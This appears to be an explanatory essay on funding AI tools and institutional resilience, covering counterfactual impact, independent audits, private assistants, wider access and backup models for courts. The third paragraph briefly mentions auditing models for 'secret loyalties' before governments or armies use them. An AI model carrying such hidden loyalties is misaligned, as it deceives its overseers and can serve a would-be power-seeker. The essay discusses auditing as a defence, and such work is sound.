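Chatbots became good at writing complaint letters without anyone having to prioritise that skill. Companies wanted models that could write anything, and people with credit problems began using them to write complaints. A funder who pays for another drafting tool may therefore only speed up the arrival of something that would soon have existed anyway.

Suppose a new legal tool would help 100,000 people a year, but general chatbots will be able to do the same job six months from now. Funding the tool helps about 50,000 people who would otherwise go without. Now suppose another project would help 10,000 people a year, and no company would pay for it during the next ten years. Funding that project helps 100,000 people over the decade, twice as many as the legal tool. Supporters of building protective tools first should therefore look for work that companies would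 not otherwise fund.

Independent evaluation matters both for everyday tools and for the largest concentrations of power. A company that sells appeal letters has little reason to pay for a trial that might show they don't work. In the extreme case, auditors would test models for secret loyalties before a government or army used them. 80,000 Hours considers such audits fairly practical, and harder for a power-seeker to misuse than detailed research into how someone might seize power. But if one company is far ahead, its own models may be the only ones good enough to examine its other models. Auditors therefore need early access to the best AI from several companies.

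OpenAI pays for the free version of ChatGPT partly with advertising, and a business that sells adverts has less incentive to build a private assistant that learns nothing about its users. People need private tools before they have anything to hide, because a journalist or union organiser can't take back what she has already told a chatbot.

Wider access could keep one group from having much better AI than everyone else, but it would also let far more people use the most dangerous capabilities to make a biological weapon than if only one developer had them. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI widely when that is safe, and otherwise sharing it with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Published rules on who gets early access would also make it harder to favour one party before an election.

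Public institutions may be the most neglected area. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than AI improves. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They were launching a research organisation on resilience, so they have some interest in calling it neglected. But the overloaded credit bureaus and complaint offices support their concern about institutions.

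If they are right about the speed of change, people will keep their economic leverage for longer and have time to strengthen courts and legislatures. If Hadshar is right to fear runaway progress, there will be much less time, which is a reason to begin with the institutions that restrain an executive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also favours resilience over emergency powers, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

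How investment in AI affects concentrated power also depends on who receives it. Hadshar's profile warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. AI that helps a tax office or a police force mostly strengthens the executive. The same money could instead help judges check claims, legislators understand a budget, or inspectors general find documents an agency is withholding.

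Those bodies also need to keep working if a company or the government withdraws their AI. A court that reviews debt claims with one company's model could keep an open-weight model ready as a replacement, even if it is slower or makes more mistakes. The court could test the backup by turning off its usual model for a day and counting the claims its staff can still review properly.
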